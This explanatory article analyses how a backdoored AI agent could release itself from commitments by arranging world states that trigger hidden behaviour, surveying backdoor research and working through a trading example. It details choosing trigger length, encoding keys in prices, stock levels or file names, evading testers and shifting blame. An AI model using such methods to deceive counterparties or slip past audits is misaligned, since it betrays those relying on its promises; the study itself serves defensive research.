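# How an AI agent could set off its own hidden behaviour by arranging the world around it

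## What does it mean for an agent to set off its own hidden behaviour through the world?

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, a firm or another program. Agents buy services, book rooms, move money and bargain with one another, and much of this work involves making promises. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi argue in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) that such promises are a problem because an agent's duties are written in instructions and agreements, and text cannot force an agent to comply. The other party often cannot see how the agent makes its choices.

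A promise of this kind can fail if whoever trains the agent plants a hidden behaviour that makes it drop the promise when some condition holds. The condition can be a password, but it can also be a state of the world, such as an object being in a certain place, a price moving in a certain way, or another agent making a certain move. If the agent can bring that state about, it can release itself from its promise, and to an onlooker it will seem to have reacted to events.

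### Commitments and policies

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A commitment can be credible even when the actor isn't bound, and a hidden exit depends on this. The agent that makes the commitment is the *committer*, and the person, firm or agent that relies on it is the *counterparty*.

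Agents' promises also fail in simpler ways. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "A colleague will call you back" from an agent that cannot pass work to any colleague. An agent with a hidden exit can keep its promise, and does so until the exit's condition holds. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) holds that releasing an agent from a promise requires standing, which normally belongs to the party to whom the promise is owed. In its tests, larger models and models that reason before answering dropped promises on anyone's direct word. An agent with a hidden exit releases itself, without involving the party to whom it owes the promise.

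A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here it is a trained neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that nobody can read as they would a contract. A counterparty might still rely on a policy, partly because game theorists have long liked the idea. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces it to Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium" of 2004, in which players commit to source code and read each other's programs before they interact. The paper adds that the scheme runs into difficulty when a player cannot fully inspect the code or when someone can change it after the inspection.

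Suppose the parties deal with the second difficulty by freezing the policy at signing and having a trusted machine confirm every day that the committer is still running that exact file. The committer then cannot swap in a different policy when the promise becomes inconvenient, but it can still change what the frozen policy sees. This gives it a reason to plant an exit in the policy before signing.

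### Backdoors and triggers

A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a chosen condition, the *trigger*, appears in the model's input. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a street-sign classifier that worked normally except when a stop sign had a particular sticker on it, which it read as a speed limit sign. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists this as the first backdoor attack of this type. A hidden exit is a backdoor that releases the committer from its commitment.

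Formally, a policy with a backdoor is two policies joined by a switch. Write $s$ for the state as the agent observes it, $a$ for an action, and $T$ for a predicate, a test that returns 1 or 0:

$$
\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{public}}(a \mid s), & T(s) = 0 \\ \pi_{\text{hidden}}(a \mid s), & T(s) = 1 \end{cases}
$$

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Plan2Cleanse* for agents trained by trial and error in games and simulators. Matsuoka (2026) uses it in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* for language-model agents, where $T$ may depend on the conversation, retrieved documents, stored memory and the surrounding software that gives the model its tools. An attacker could in principle add a second network that watches for the trigger. But, as Gu and colleagues explain, the user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker has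 to train the recogniser into the same weights that do the model's ordinary task, which leaves no separate switch to find in the file.

$T$ takes the observed state as its argument, so a condition that holds in the world but never reaches the agent's inputs has no effect. The state can also include history. Chen and colleagues consider triggers that consist of a sequence of moves, sometimes over tens or hundreds of time steps, and record in the state that the sequence has occurred. The formula therefore covers a policy that changes permanently once some pattern has occurred.

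A *typed key* is a trigger that someone enters directly into the model's input, such as a secret string. A *world trigger* is a state of the environment that reaches the model through its ordinary observations. Matsuoka lists several triggers that are not strings, including the content of a web page or email, the agent's permissions, and a state that builds up over many turns of conversation. He also says that someone building a backdoor wants the hidden behaviour to work when the trigger is present ($T = 1$), the model to be normally useful when it is absent ($T = 0$), and accidental activation to be rare.

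### The running example

Agent A promises to supply agent B with a fixed quantity of some commodity every day for 100 days, at a fixed price. A has to buy its own stock on the open market, so its policy reads the public spot price, which is the price there for immediate delivery. The policy normally supplies B, but A's owner has trained it to stop permanently if the spot price follows a certain pattern, such as four daily closes that go down, up, down and up by nearly the same small amount. A also trades in that market, in volumes large enough to move the price a little. A would be better off without the commitment whenever the spot price is well above the price it promised to B.

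The pattern is an ordinary one. *BACKTIME* (2024), on backdoors in models that forecast several series of numbers at once, includes a simple experiment whose trigger is four successive values: −0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05. Later work in the same line, *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), separates the time when an attacker alters the past data from the time when the effect shows, and counts finance among the fields that depend on such forecasts. In both papers the attacker edits the numbers that the model reads, whereas A changes them only by buying and selling, which moves the price itself.

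If the contract had an open escape clause stating that A may stop when the spot price passes some level, B could price that in or refuse it. B can do neither with $T$ because B does not know it exists.

### The defining condition

The subject requires one thing beyond an ordinary backdoor: the committer must be able to act so as to make $T$ more likely to come true. In the example,

$$
\Pr(T \text{ fires within 100 days} \mid A \text{ trades for the pattern}) > \Pr(T \text{ fires within 100 days} \mid A \text{ trades as usual})
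$$

where "as usual" means the trading A would have done if its policy had no exit. The *natural firing rate* is how often the trigger would occur if nobody tried to bring it about. Some invented figures show why both sides of the inequality matter. If the pattern completes by chance on one day in 10,000, it will turn up somewhere in the 100 days with a probability of about 1 percent. If deliberate trading produces it half the time, three attempts take twelve days and succeed at least once with a probability of seven in eight. And B, replaying 1,000 days of old prices through the policy before signing, would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the exit fire.

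A good exit for the committer is therefore an event that rarely happens on its own but is easy to produce on purpose. A strong earthquake is rare, but it can't be produced on purpose. "The price rises two days running" is easy to bring about, but it happens all the time, so the exit would show up in the first week of testing. It would also cancel the contract in months when A wanted to keep it.

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) calls a trigger *in-distribution* if it is a pattern inside $\Omega$, the set of all observations that the environment can produce. In the video game Breakout, such a trigger might be the ball reaching one particular position at a particular speed and in a particular direction, whereas a greyed-out pixel in the corner of the screen, which the game never draws, lies outside $\Omega$. *Mitigating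 Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) starts from the common assumption that triggers appear only after an adversary intervenes, but then treats in-distribution triggers as combinations of conditions that are extremely rare in nature. Because these combinations are rare but possible, A has the excuse that the pattern could have come about by itself.

### Three ways for the condition to come true

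In the natural case, the spot price traces the pattern because thousands of traders who have never heard of A or B happened to push it that way.

Or one identifiable party may produce the trigger pattern without knowing what it does, as when a fund sells in four instalments for its own reasons. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* that when the trigger is a common phrase or goal, such as buying sneakers, ordinary users will set off the backdoor by using the agent, which benefits the attacker.

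A could instead arrange the trigger. An *engineered trigger* is a world trigger that the committer brings about, directly or through others, in order to activate the backdoor. For example, A might act through the fund by placing orders that it expects the fund's trading program to respond to by selling. The trigger is then engineered, even though the fund is as unwitting as before.

The policy behaves identically in all these cases, since it receives the same $s$ and $T(s)$ equals 1. B also sees the same thing each time, a run of prices followed by a missed delivery. The cases differ in who did what earlier, and why.

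Influence alone does not show that an agent engineered its own trigger. An action is *pivotal* if the condition would not have been met without it, and A's trades could be pivotal by accident if it buys stock to meet B's orders, the price jumps, and the jump completes the pattern. Learning systems often affect their own inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term in its title for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, as when a recommender system alters its users' tastes or drives some of them away. The paper also showed that some changes to the learning algorithm, such as adding an outer loop that learns how to learn, can lead a system to exploit this influence although nobody designed it to. A policy might conceivably drift towards its own trigger in the same way, without anyone planning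 it. Whether that counts as engineered is a hard question, and it remains a borderline case under the definition used here, which requires a purpose.

### Why blocking typed keys is not enough

A typed key has to reach the policy through an input channel, so B can ask that, after signing, the policy accept only orders in a fixed format, with no free text, and that a third party log every message. This is a sensible precaution against a secret string, especially because testing may never find the string. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that cryptography can hide a keyed backdoor from any efficient test.

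B cannot close the price feed in the same way. A needs it to buy stock, and a policy without market data could not keep the promise either. Other agents also need input from their environment. Yang and colleagues model each observation as the environment's response to the agent's previous action, and in one of their attacks the trigger is in such an observation, not in the user's request. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a particular file in a directory that the agent lists. For trading agents, *TradeTrap* (2025) lists incoming market data and news as one of four places where someone can interfere with the agent's work.

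Checking that the inputs are authentic does not help, because the prices are real. If B insisted on a signed price feed straight from the exchange, the signature would be valid. A filter for abnormal inputs would also catch little if the pattern lies inside $\Omega$. B could ask for a policy that sees less, such as only weekly averages, and this would probably make some triggers harder to use. But it would also make A worse at buying stock, and the policy could still have a trigger made of weekly averages.

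### How this differs from an attack by an outsider

Nearly all research on backdoors assumes that the attacker and the model's owner are different parties. Gu and colleagues model a user who gets a network from a trainer and accepts it if it scores well enough on test data the trainer has not seen. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that orders a loan classifier from a dishonest provider. In *PNAct* (2025), the user outsources the training or downloads a finished model, and the attacker later activates the backdoor by altering the model's input or modifying the environment. The formal treatment closest to A's trading is probably *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), where the attacker activates the backdoor by changing how likely the system is to move from one state to another. There too, a victim adopts the policy without knowing that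 it contains a backdoor.

In the running example, A's owner planted the exit, owns and runs the policy, and gains when the exit fires. B loses, despite never having run the model. These roles differ from the usual ones, so some of the usual thinking about hidden behaviour doesn't apply.

Defences that retrain a suspect model or prune away parts of it assume that its owner wants it clean. A's owner has full access to the weights but doesn't want to clean them, while B wants them cleaned but lacks that access. Chen and colleagues search for triggers by looking for sequences of moves that give the backdoored agent low returns, which makes sense when the backdoor is sabotage. But A's exit raises A's returns, so their search would miss it. B would have to score the search by its own losses instead.

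An outsider must also find a way to reach the victim's surroundings, whereas A is already in the market every day on legitimate business. If the exit is discovered, A can pretend to be the injured party and blame whoever supplied the training data. Existing research would make that story plausible.

The closest concept in current research is the secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The actor may be an executive at an AI company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* allows for a loyalty that activates only on a narrow trigger, which can be a signal from the environment. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that in a standard backdoor the attacker fixes both trigger and behaviour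 during training, so the model responds by reflex, whereas a loyal model judges for itself when and how to act. A's exit is a reflex, but the decision to make trades that create the pattern requires judgement. That decision could come from a human trader at A's firm, from a separate program, or from the same network that handles the deliveries. In the last case the network would need something like knowledge of its own trigger, which is a much stronger assumption than the first two cases require.

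*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might bind themselves to one another, raised the general worry before most of this work. It considers agents that rebuild themselves to be transparent and then allow inspection, and argues that checking whether such an agent had secretly changed something relevant in its environment beforehand would still take substantial resources. It adds that even with simple automatic devices, which respond to the world in a fixed and visible way, a clever agent may still arrange the surroundings so that it can defect. The essay does not explain how, but one way is to plant a trigger and have some influence over the state that satisfies it.

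## How much of a secret key can the state of the world carry?

A committer that sets off its own exit by arranging its surroundings is in effect sending a message to its frozen policy. For a good exit, the message must be long enough that it rarely occurs by accident and short enough that the committer can easily produce it on purpose. Cryptographers measure the length of a key in bits, and $k$ bits allow $2^k$ different keys. Similarly, a state of the world that occurs by chance once in $2^k$ observations is worth $k$ bits. The price pattern in the running example occurs by chance on one day in 10,000, so it is worth about 13 bits.

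### A key in the last digits of a loan

In Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example, a bank's dishonest provider, "Snoogle", plants a backdoor in the loan classifier and then sells advice to borrowers. The classifier sees each applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Snoogle tells each borrower how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

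This key is typed into a form, but it is already a very small fact about the world, because an applicant who asks for $20,417.36 instead of $20,400 really does want to borrow that amount. Nothing on the form is false, so the bank could verify every line without discovering the key.

The formal definition has two algorithms. *Backdoor* does the training and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $bk$. *Activate* takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns a slightly different input $x'$ on which the classifier gives the opposite answer:

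$$
x' = \text{Activate}(x; bk), \qquad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)
$$

Snoogle uses Activate to produce the advice it sells. A would use it to plan a small set of trades that would move prices from today's levels to ones that release A when the policy receives them. This is harder for A, which has to move a market, than for Snoogle's customers, who only have to change digits on a form.

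A backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish a model produced by Backdoor from one trained honestly. In the black-box version, the tester can feed the model any inputs and look at the answers. In the white-box version, the tester also gets the weights, the architecture and the training data.

### Why a common event cannot be an undetectable trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues note that, under their definition, triggered inputs must have "vanishing density" in ordinary data. If a trigger appears in an ordinary input with probability $p$, a tester who draws $N$ such inputs will see it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in 1,000, a few thousand samples will almost certainly include it. Everyday events such as a two-day price rise are therefore too common to serve as undetectable triggers, however well someone hides the mechanism in the weights.

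The trigger has to be hard to guess as well as rare, because a black-box tester may choose its inputs. A spot price of exactly zero may be missing from fifty years of records, but B would probably think of trying it. A price that moves down, up, down, up by equal amounts is also a weak choice, because a tester who works through simple patterns will soon reach it. To be safe from a determined search, A has to pick its pattern at random from a very large set of equally unremarkable ones.

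### From a checksum to a signature

The simplest construction in the paper shows why this is feasible at all. It divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$ and fixes a secret string $v$ of $n$ bits. The trigger condition is

$$
T(x) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \mathrm{sgn}(x_j) = v_i \Big)
$$

Here $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 0 for a negative number and 1 otherwise, and the inner sum indicates only whether a group has an odd or even number of ones. The condition holds if all $n$ groups match the secret string $v$. For any given input, a randomly chosen $v$ matches with probability $2^{-n}$, but someone who knows $v$ can make any input match by flipping at most $n$ signs, one per group. Each extra bit requires at most one more flip from the attacker and halves the chance of an accidental match. The same arithmetic applies to a hidden exit in the world, provided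 that A can set each bit reliably.

The checksum has two faults. Anyone who inspects the network can find it, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can learn to produce more. Goldwasser and colleagues fix the second fault with a *digital signature*, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret signing key can compute, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. They add a checking circuit that runs alongside the original model $h$. The input splits into some content $w$, one bit $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and room for a signature $\sigma$:

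$$
\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The model contains only the public key. A tester who reads the weights may well notice the checking circuit, so the proof covers only black-box undetectability. But even that tester cannot efficiently find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing earlier examples of such inputs does not help anyone make a new one, a property the paper calls *non-replicability*.

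A would have good reason to want this property. If its exit responds to a fixed price pattern, B's records will contain that pattern once the exit has fired. A rival who learned the pattern could shut down A's deliveries under every other contract that uses the same policy. If the exit instead requires a signature that covers the date and the contract number, a rival can't use the old record this way. B could still make the frozen policy stop again by replaying the recorded inputs through it.

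Retraining the policy a little wouldn't necessarily help B either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent version, one layer deeper, that further training by the usual method, gradient descent, leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs while the policy runs can blur a small trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design around it.

The white-box undetectable backdoor uses a simpler type of model, called *random Fourier features*, which passes the input through a layer of random weights and cosines and trains only the final layer. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but rigs the random number generator. Multiplying any row of the rigged weights by the secret key gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which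 flips all the signs and reverses the model's answer. Telling rigged weights from properly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. The drawback is that the backdoor is easy to copy, since the same key works on every input and one triggered example reveals the key.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements this construction with two ordinary Python libraries and no special cryptographic software. The paper's statistical tests found no difference between clean and rigged models. The paper does not reproduce the hardness argument, so its result mainly shows that planting such a backdoor takes no rare skill.

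### Do the proofs reach the networks that agents run on?

The large language models behind most agents are much more complex than one layer of cosines. In 2024, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided that honest developers also put their finished networks through *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The backdoored network then looks like any other scrambled network. In the version for ordinary numerical inputs, the key consists of a secret seed and a signature in the least significant bits.

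Text has no least significant bits to carry the key, so for language models the wording of the prompt carries it, using steganography (hiding one message inside another). This version drops the signature, so observers can copy its trigger. It is still the closest version to a world trigger for an agent that reads web pages, because A could publish a dull press release whose phrasing contains the key and wait for its policy to read the news. The weak point is the obfuscation. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls such constructions far from practical, and B could refuse to rely on an obfuscated policy.

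Several constructions from 2026 don't use obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues plant backdoors in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling a backdoored network from a clean one, and the chance shrinks as the compression increases. Unusually, the key lets its holder change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. An exit of this type would presumably be a policy that fails to react to something, such as an incoming order.

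Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, plant backdoors in image classifiers already trained by someone else. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded between 93.5 and 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the network. It lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across their tests. Three established detectors did little better than guessing. Their proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the clean one with random noise added by the attackers. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training never produces such a noisy copy. The objection seems right, because B would be comparing A's policy with normally trained ones. Eggen and colleagues' own method amplifies a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart,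 and they conjecture that no practical test can detect the change.

In these image attacks, the trigger is a precise numerical change to the input. An attacker can make such a change much more easily by editing a file than by moving objects in front of a camera.

The usual way to plant a backdoor in a language model is to train it on examples, and the result for this method favours B. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a secret trigger rule that enters training only through labels marking each example as a trigger or not. A training procedure that installs the rule this way also learns it from the examples, so B could recover the rule by running the same procedure on as many labelled examples as A used. This also means A can't use examples to install a rule that is too hard to learn from them.

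Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When it depended on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. So if A wants its policy to check signatures, it has to get the checker into the weights some other way. Eggen and colleagues point to work by Draguns and colleagues, who compiled cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights but did not make them undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Kaneko's results give B only limited reassurance, because B needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an exit that ends a contract the first time it fires supplies only one.

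Could B at least recognise the trigger at the moment it appears? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat this as a game. The attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on one trigger input and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender sees the function and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is roughly

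$$
1 - c \cdot d \cdot \varepsilon
$$

where $c$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different behaviours this class of functions can express. A rare trigger therefore makes this kind of defence easier. The defender learns from ordinary cases what the function normally does and raises the alarm when the answer on the new input differs, and a rare trigger hardly contaminates those cases.

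This is only partly encouraging for B. For large networks $d$ is enormous, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient defence exists for programs in general. The theorem also requires the trigger to be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. A designs its policy and trigger together, a case the theorem has to exclude.

### The environment as a channel

Even if A has a policy that recognises a key, A still has to get the key into the policy's observations while doing its normal work, ideally without losing money. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) studies a closely related problem called a *Markov coding game*. A sender receives a private message and then carries out a task, such as playing a video game. A receiver watches what happened and guesses the message. The two share a reward for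 the task and a bonus for a correct guess, and the sender can communicate only through how it performs the task.

A small example from the paper shows how communicating can lower the sender's score. The sender has three actions, worth 4, 3 and 0 points, and has to convey one of two equally likely messages. If it always takes the 4-point action, the receiver can only guess the message. If it uses the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, the receiver is always right, but sending this one bit lowers the sender's average score by half a point, to 3.5. If two actions had been worth 4 points each, the sender could have conveyed the bit without losing any points.

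The MEME algorithm looks for ways to send such bits with little or no loss of score. It first trains a policy to score well while keeping its choices as random as it can, with a setting that controls the balance between the two aims. Then, at every step, it pairs the possible messages with the possible actions so that the chosen action is as informative about the message as possible. The pairing leaves the probability of each action, averaged over messages, unchanged, so the expected score is unchanged too. The receiver knows both the policy and the pairing rule, so it can work out the message from the actions.

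On a small grid where the sender had eight moves to cross from corner to corner, MEME conveyed one of 128 messages with optimal or nearly optimal results. A more conventional learning method conveyed the message only slightly more than half the time, even with a perfect receiver. The larger tests used Cartpole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and the video game Pong. The sender transmitted black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels (256 bits) through Cartpole and 22 by 22 pixels (484 bits) through Pong. With suitable settings, the receiver recovered every pixel and the sender still achieved the maximum score.

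Sokota and colleagues then added actuator noise, so the game sometimes replaced the sender's action with a random one. At 5 percent noise, Cartpole play stayed perfect and the damage to the image was hard to see. In Pong the image arrived intact, but the sender won only about 80 percent of its games. At 50 percent, both the play and the message were badly degraded. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that conveys more information in the same setting. It does so partly by exploiting knowledge of which messages are likely, which would not help A much because all values of a random key are equally likely.

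So an agent can write hundreds of bits into its behaviour without performing any worse. In the running example, the sender is whoever trades for A and the receiver is A's own frozen policy. A's task is easier than the one in the experiments in that the policy needs to recognise only one message. It is harder in that the receiver in Pong saw every action exactly, whereas A's policy observes a market price that thousands of other people also move. A signature is also worthless if one bit is wrong, whereas an image with three wrong pixels is still good. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the signature version would be less brittle with an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that a reader can repair mistakes. Those spare bits make the message longer.

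Sokota and colleagues also point out that a sender could deny having communicated, since its actions follow the usual probabilities. They do so only on average over all messages, so A could deny a single attempt if it chose the key at random. If that attempt failed and A kept sending the same key, its trades would begin to repeat in a way that ordinary trading doesn't.

### How often a key turns up by accident

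If the policy observes the world once a minute, the observations are independent, and all states are equally likely, a trigger of $k$ bits fires by chance once every $2^k$ minutes on average.

| Length of trigger | Average wait for a chance firing | Chance of an accident in 100 days | Chance that a million random tests reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 hours (about 1.4 firings a day) | practically certain | practically certain |
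| 20 bits | 2 years | 13% | 61% |
| 30 bits | 2,000 years | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 40 bits | 2 million years | 1 in 7.6 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

A 10-bit exit is useless to A because it would end the contract on the first day. At 20 bits, the exit will probably survive the contract but may not survive B's tests. At 40 bits, both risks are negligible.

The length of key that A needs depends heavily on how often the policy observes the world. With one observation a day, as in the running example, a 10-bit trigger fires by chance about once in three years and a 20-bit trigger about once in 2,900 years. A can use a shorter key when observations are less frequent.

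B can still find a 40-bit key by search, because it doesn't have to wait for the world to produce the states. If B can run the policy on a million invented states a second, which is plausible for a small network, it can try all $2^{40}$ possibilities in 13 days. If the policy is a large language model that B can run on only a hundred states a second, the same search takes about 350 years. An 80-bit key would take too long to find at either speed.

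Real states are also less random than assumed in the table. Prices cluster at round numbers, so requiring a price to end in 00 adds much less than the 6.6 bits that two random digits would give. Conditions tend to persist from one minute to the next, so a trigger that fires by chance would often fire several times close together, with longer gaps between these groups.

Noise is the larger problem for A. If A sets each bit correctly 95 percent of the time, it gets all 40 right on only 13 percent of attempts. It could train the policy to accept any pattern with up to four wrong bits, which raises the success rate to 95 percent. But then about 100,000 different patterns trigger the exit, which makes the key effectively nearly 17 bits shorter and cuts the average wait for an accidental trigger from two million years to about 20.

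### Which states have room for a key?

The estimates in this part are inferred rather than measured. A digital signature takes hundreds of bits (512 in Ed25519, a widely used scheme), so the signature-based exit needs an environment whose state can hold about as much information as a game of Pong.

Market prices can carry only a little of a key, because A can influence the price but other traders largely decide the final digits. Suppose A can make the price move in the direction it wants on three days out of four. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, each day then carries about 0.19 bits, so the whole 100-day contract can carry about 19 bits. The running example gave A far more influence, since it assumed A could produce a 13-bit pattern in four days with a 50% chance of success. That might be realistic in a thinly traded market, but even there the price could not carry a signature.

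Quantities that A sets itself are much better for carrying a key. The policy needs A's stock level as an input. If A can keep anything between 1,000 and 2,023 units in its warehouse at no real cost, the stock level carries 10 bits, and the policy reads it without error. Four days of stock levels make a 40-bit key, and a signature would take 52 days. The amount on the loan application is another such quantity.

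File names can carry the most bits. Software often gives temporary files long, random-looking names, and a name of 64 hexadecimal digits holds 256 bits. The names of two such files in a directory that the agent lists could hold a complete Ed25519 signature, and neither would look out of place. But a signature stored this way is so close to a typed key that B can treat it as one, by logging the directory or asking for a policy that never receives file names.

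Physical objects fall in between. An object that can stand in eight places, face four ways and have one of eight colours carries 8 bits, so five of them could in principle carry 40. Only coarse features like these are likely to remain readable in a camera image. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the signature construction for image classifiers by hiding the signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels. This works in a digital file, but a camera pointed at a real scene fills those bits with noise.

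This suggests that most of what A could arrange in a market or a room could carry a key of perhaps 10 to 40 bits, but not a signature. A also has a reason to stay near the bottom of that range. If B discovered a 13-bit pattern, A could still blame it on bad luck, but nobody would believe that a 40-bit pattern was a coincidence.

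## Do physical objects and positions work as triggers?

The estimate that five objects in a room could carry 40 bits assumes that the policy reads every object correctly. Researchers have tested simpler triggers, usually one object or one position, on face recognition systems, object detectors and robots, and the results vary widely.

As an example of a hidden exit, suppose A has promised to pack one order a day for B with a robot arm. A's owner has trained the arm's policy to botch the job when a certain cup is on the table, or when the arm starts from a certain position. A then needs to know how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour, which researchers call the attack success rate, and how often something that merely resembles the trigger sets the behaviour off by accident.

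### Ordinary objects in photographs

Gu and colleagues gave a single example in 2017, a sticker on a stop sign. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passananti and colleagues tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, who wore the objects in some of the pictures, so the triggers did not have to be edited in. They trained three standard image networks to tell the volunteers apart, and planted a backdoor in each that made it identify anyone wearing a particular object as a particular person. The table gives the share of test photographs in which the object produced the planted identity. Without a backdoor, the figure would be about 10 percent.

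| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Six of the objects worked nearly every time, except for the white tape on DenseNet. The earrings worked less well and also reduced the networks' accuracy on photographs without any trigger, which fell from 100 to 63 percent for DenseNet. The networks rely mostly on the middle of the face and little on its edges, where earrings sit. Size does not explain the earrings' poor results, since the tattoos were about as small. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face, its success rate on VGG16 rose to 99 percent. When they moved the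 sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck, the rates fell to 81 and 72 percent. A trigger seems to work best in the part of the image that the network already uses for its task, which for a packing arm would be the table and the goods.

Poor image quality was less of a problem. Blur, noise and heavy compression did little to weaken the two larger objects as triggers. The bandana still worked in 95 percent of stills from new videos filmed in a different place.

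Look-alikes are a bigger problem for A. Wenger and colleagues photographed people in 26 other accessories, including scarves, hats, masks and jewellery, to measure how often these set off the backdoor. In networks with the bandana trigger, more than half of the accessories set it off over 50 percent of the time. Networks with the sunglasses trigger responded to the accessories only about 20 percent of the time, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set them off. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses, so these networks had learned not to respond to glasses alone. After the researchers removed those three people and trained the networks again, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

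How precise a trigger is depends on what else is in the training data. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in other bandanas reduced the false activations but didn't end them. A's owner could anticipate some look-alikes and prepare the policy for them, but someone may eventually put down an object that nobody anticipated.

### Place, distance and angle

A trigger can also fail if it is slightly out of place. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, trained classifiers for small pictures with a hidden trigger, a grey square of three by three pixels. The square worked every time in its training position. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the success rate to below 50 percent, and mirroring the whole picture cut the rate to about 1 percent. Darkening the square also made it much less effective.

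These were edited images, and the weakness came from training with a square that never moved. When Li and colleagues varied the triggers' position and size in training, the triggers still worked on mirrored and shrunken images in nearly all cases. In a small demonstration with printed pictures photographed from near and far, only the version with varied training worked.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, measured how distance and angle affect triggers in real scenes. They planted a backdoor in an object detector, a program that finds things like cars and pedestrians in a camera image. A trigger anywhere in view makes the detector either report many nonexistent objects or miss real ones. They filmed their triggers from one to five metres away and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees, dividing each range into five zones and taking 100 frames in each zone.

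A detector trained on one fixed picture of a basketball responded to that picture in 95 percent of frames from straight ahead, but in only about 15 percent from far to either side and in none from the farthest zone. A detector trained on varied images of basketballs and tested with a real ball responded in 92 percent of frames from straight ahead, about 59 percent from the sides and 40 percent from the farthest zone. Averaged over all zones, it responded to the real ball in about three quarters of frames.

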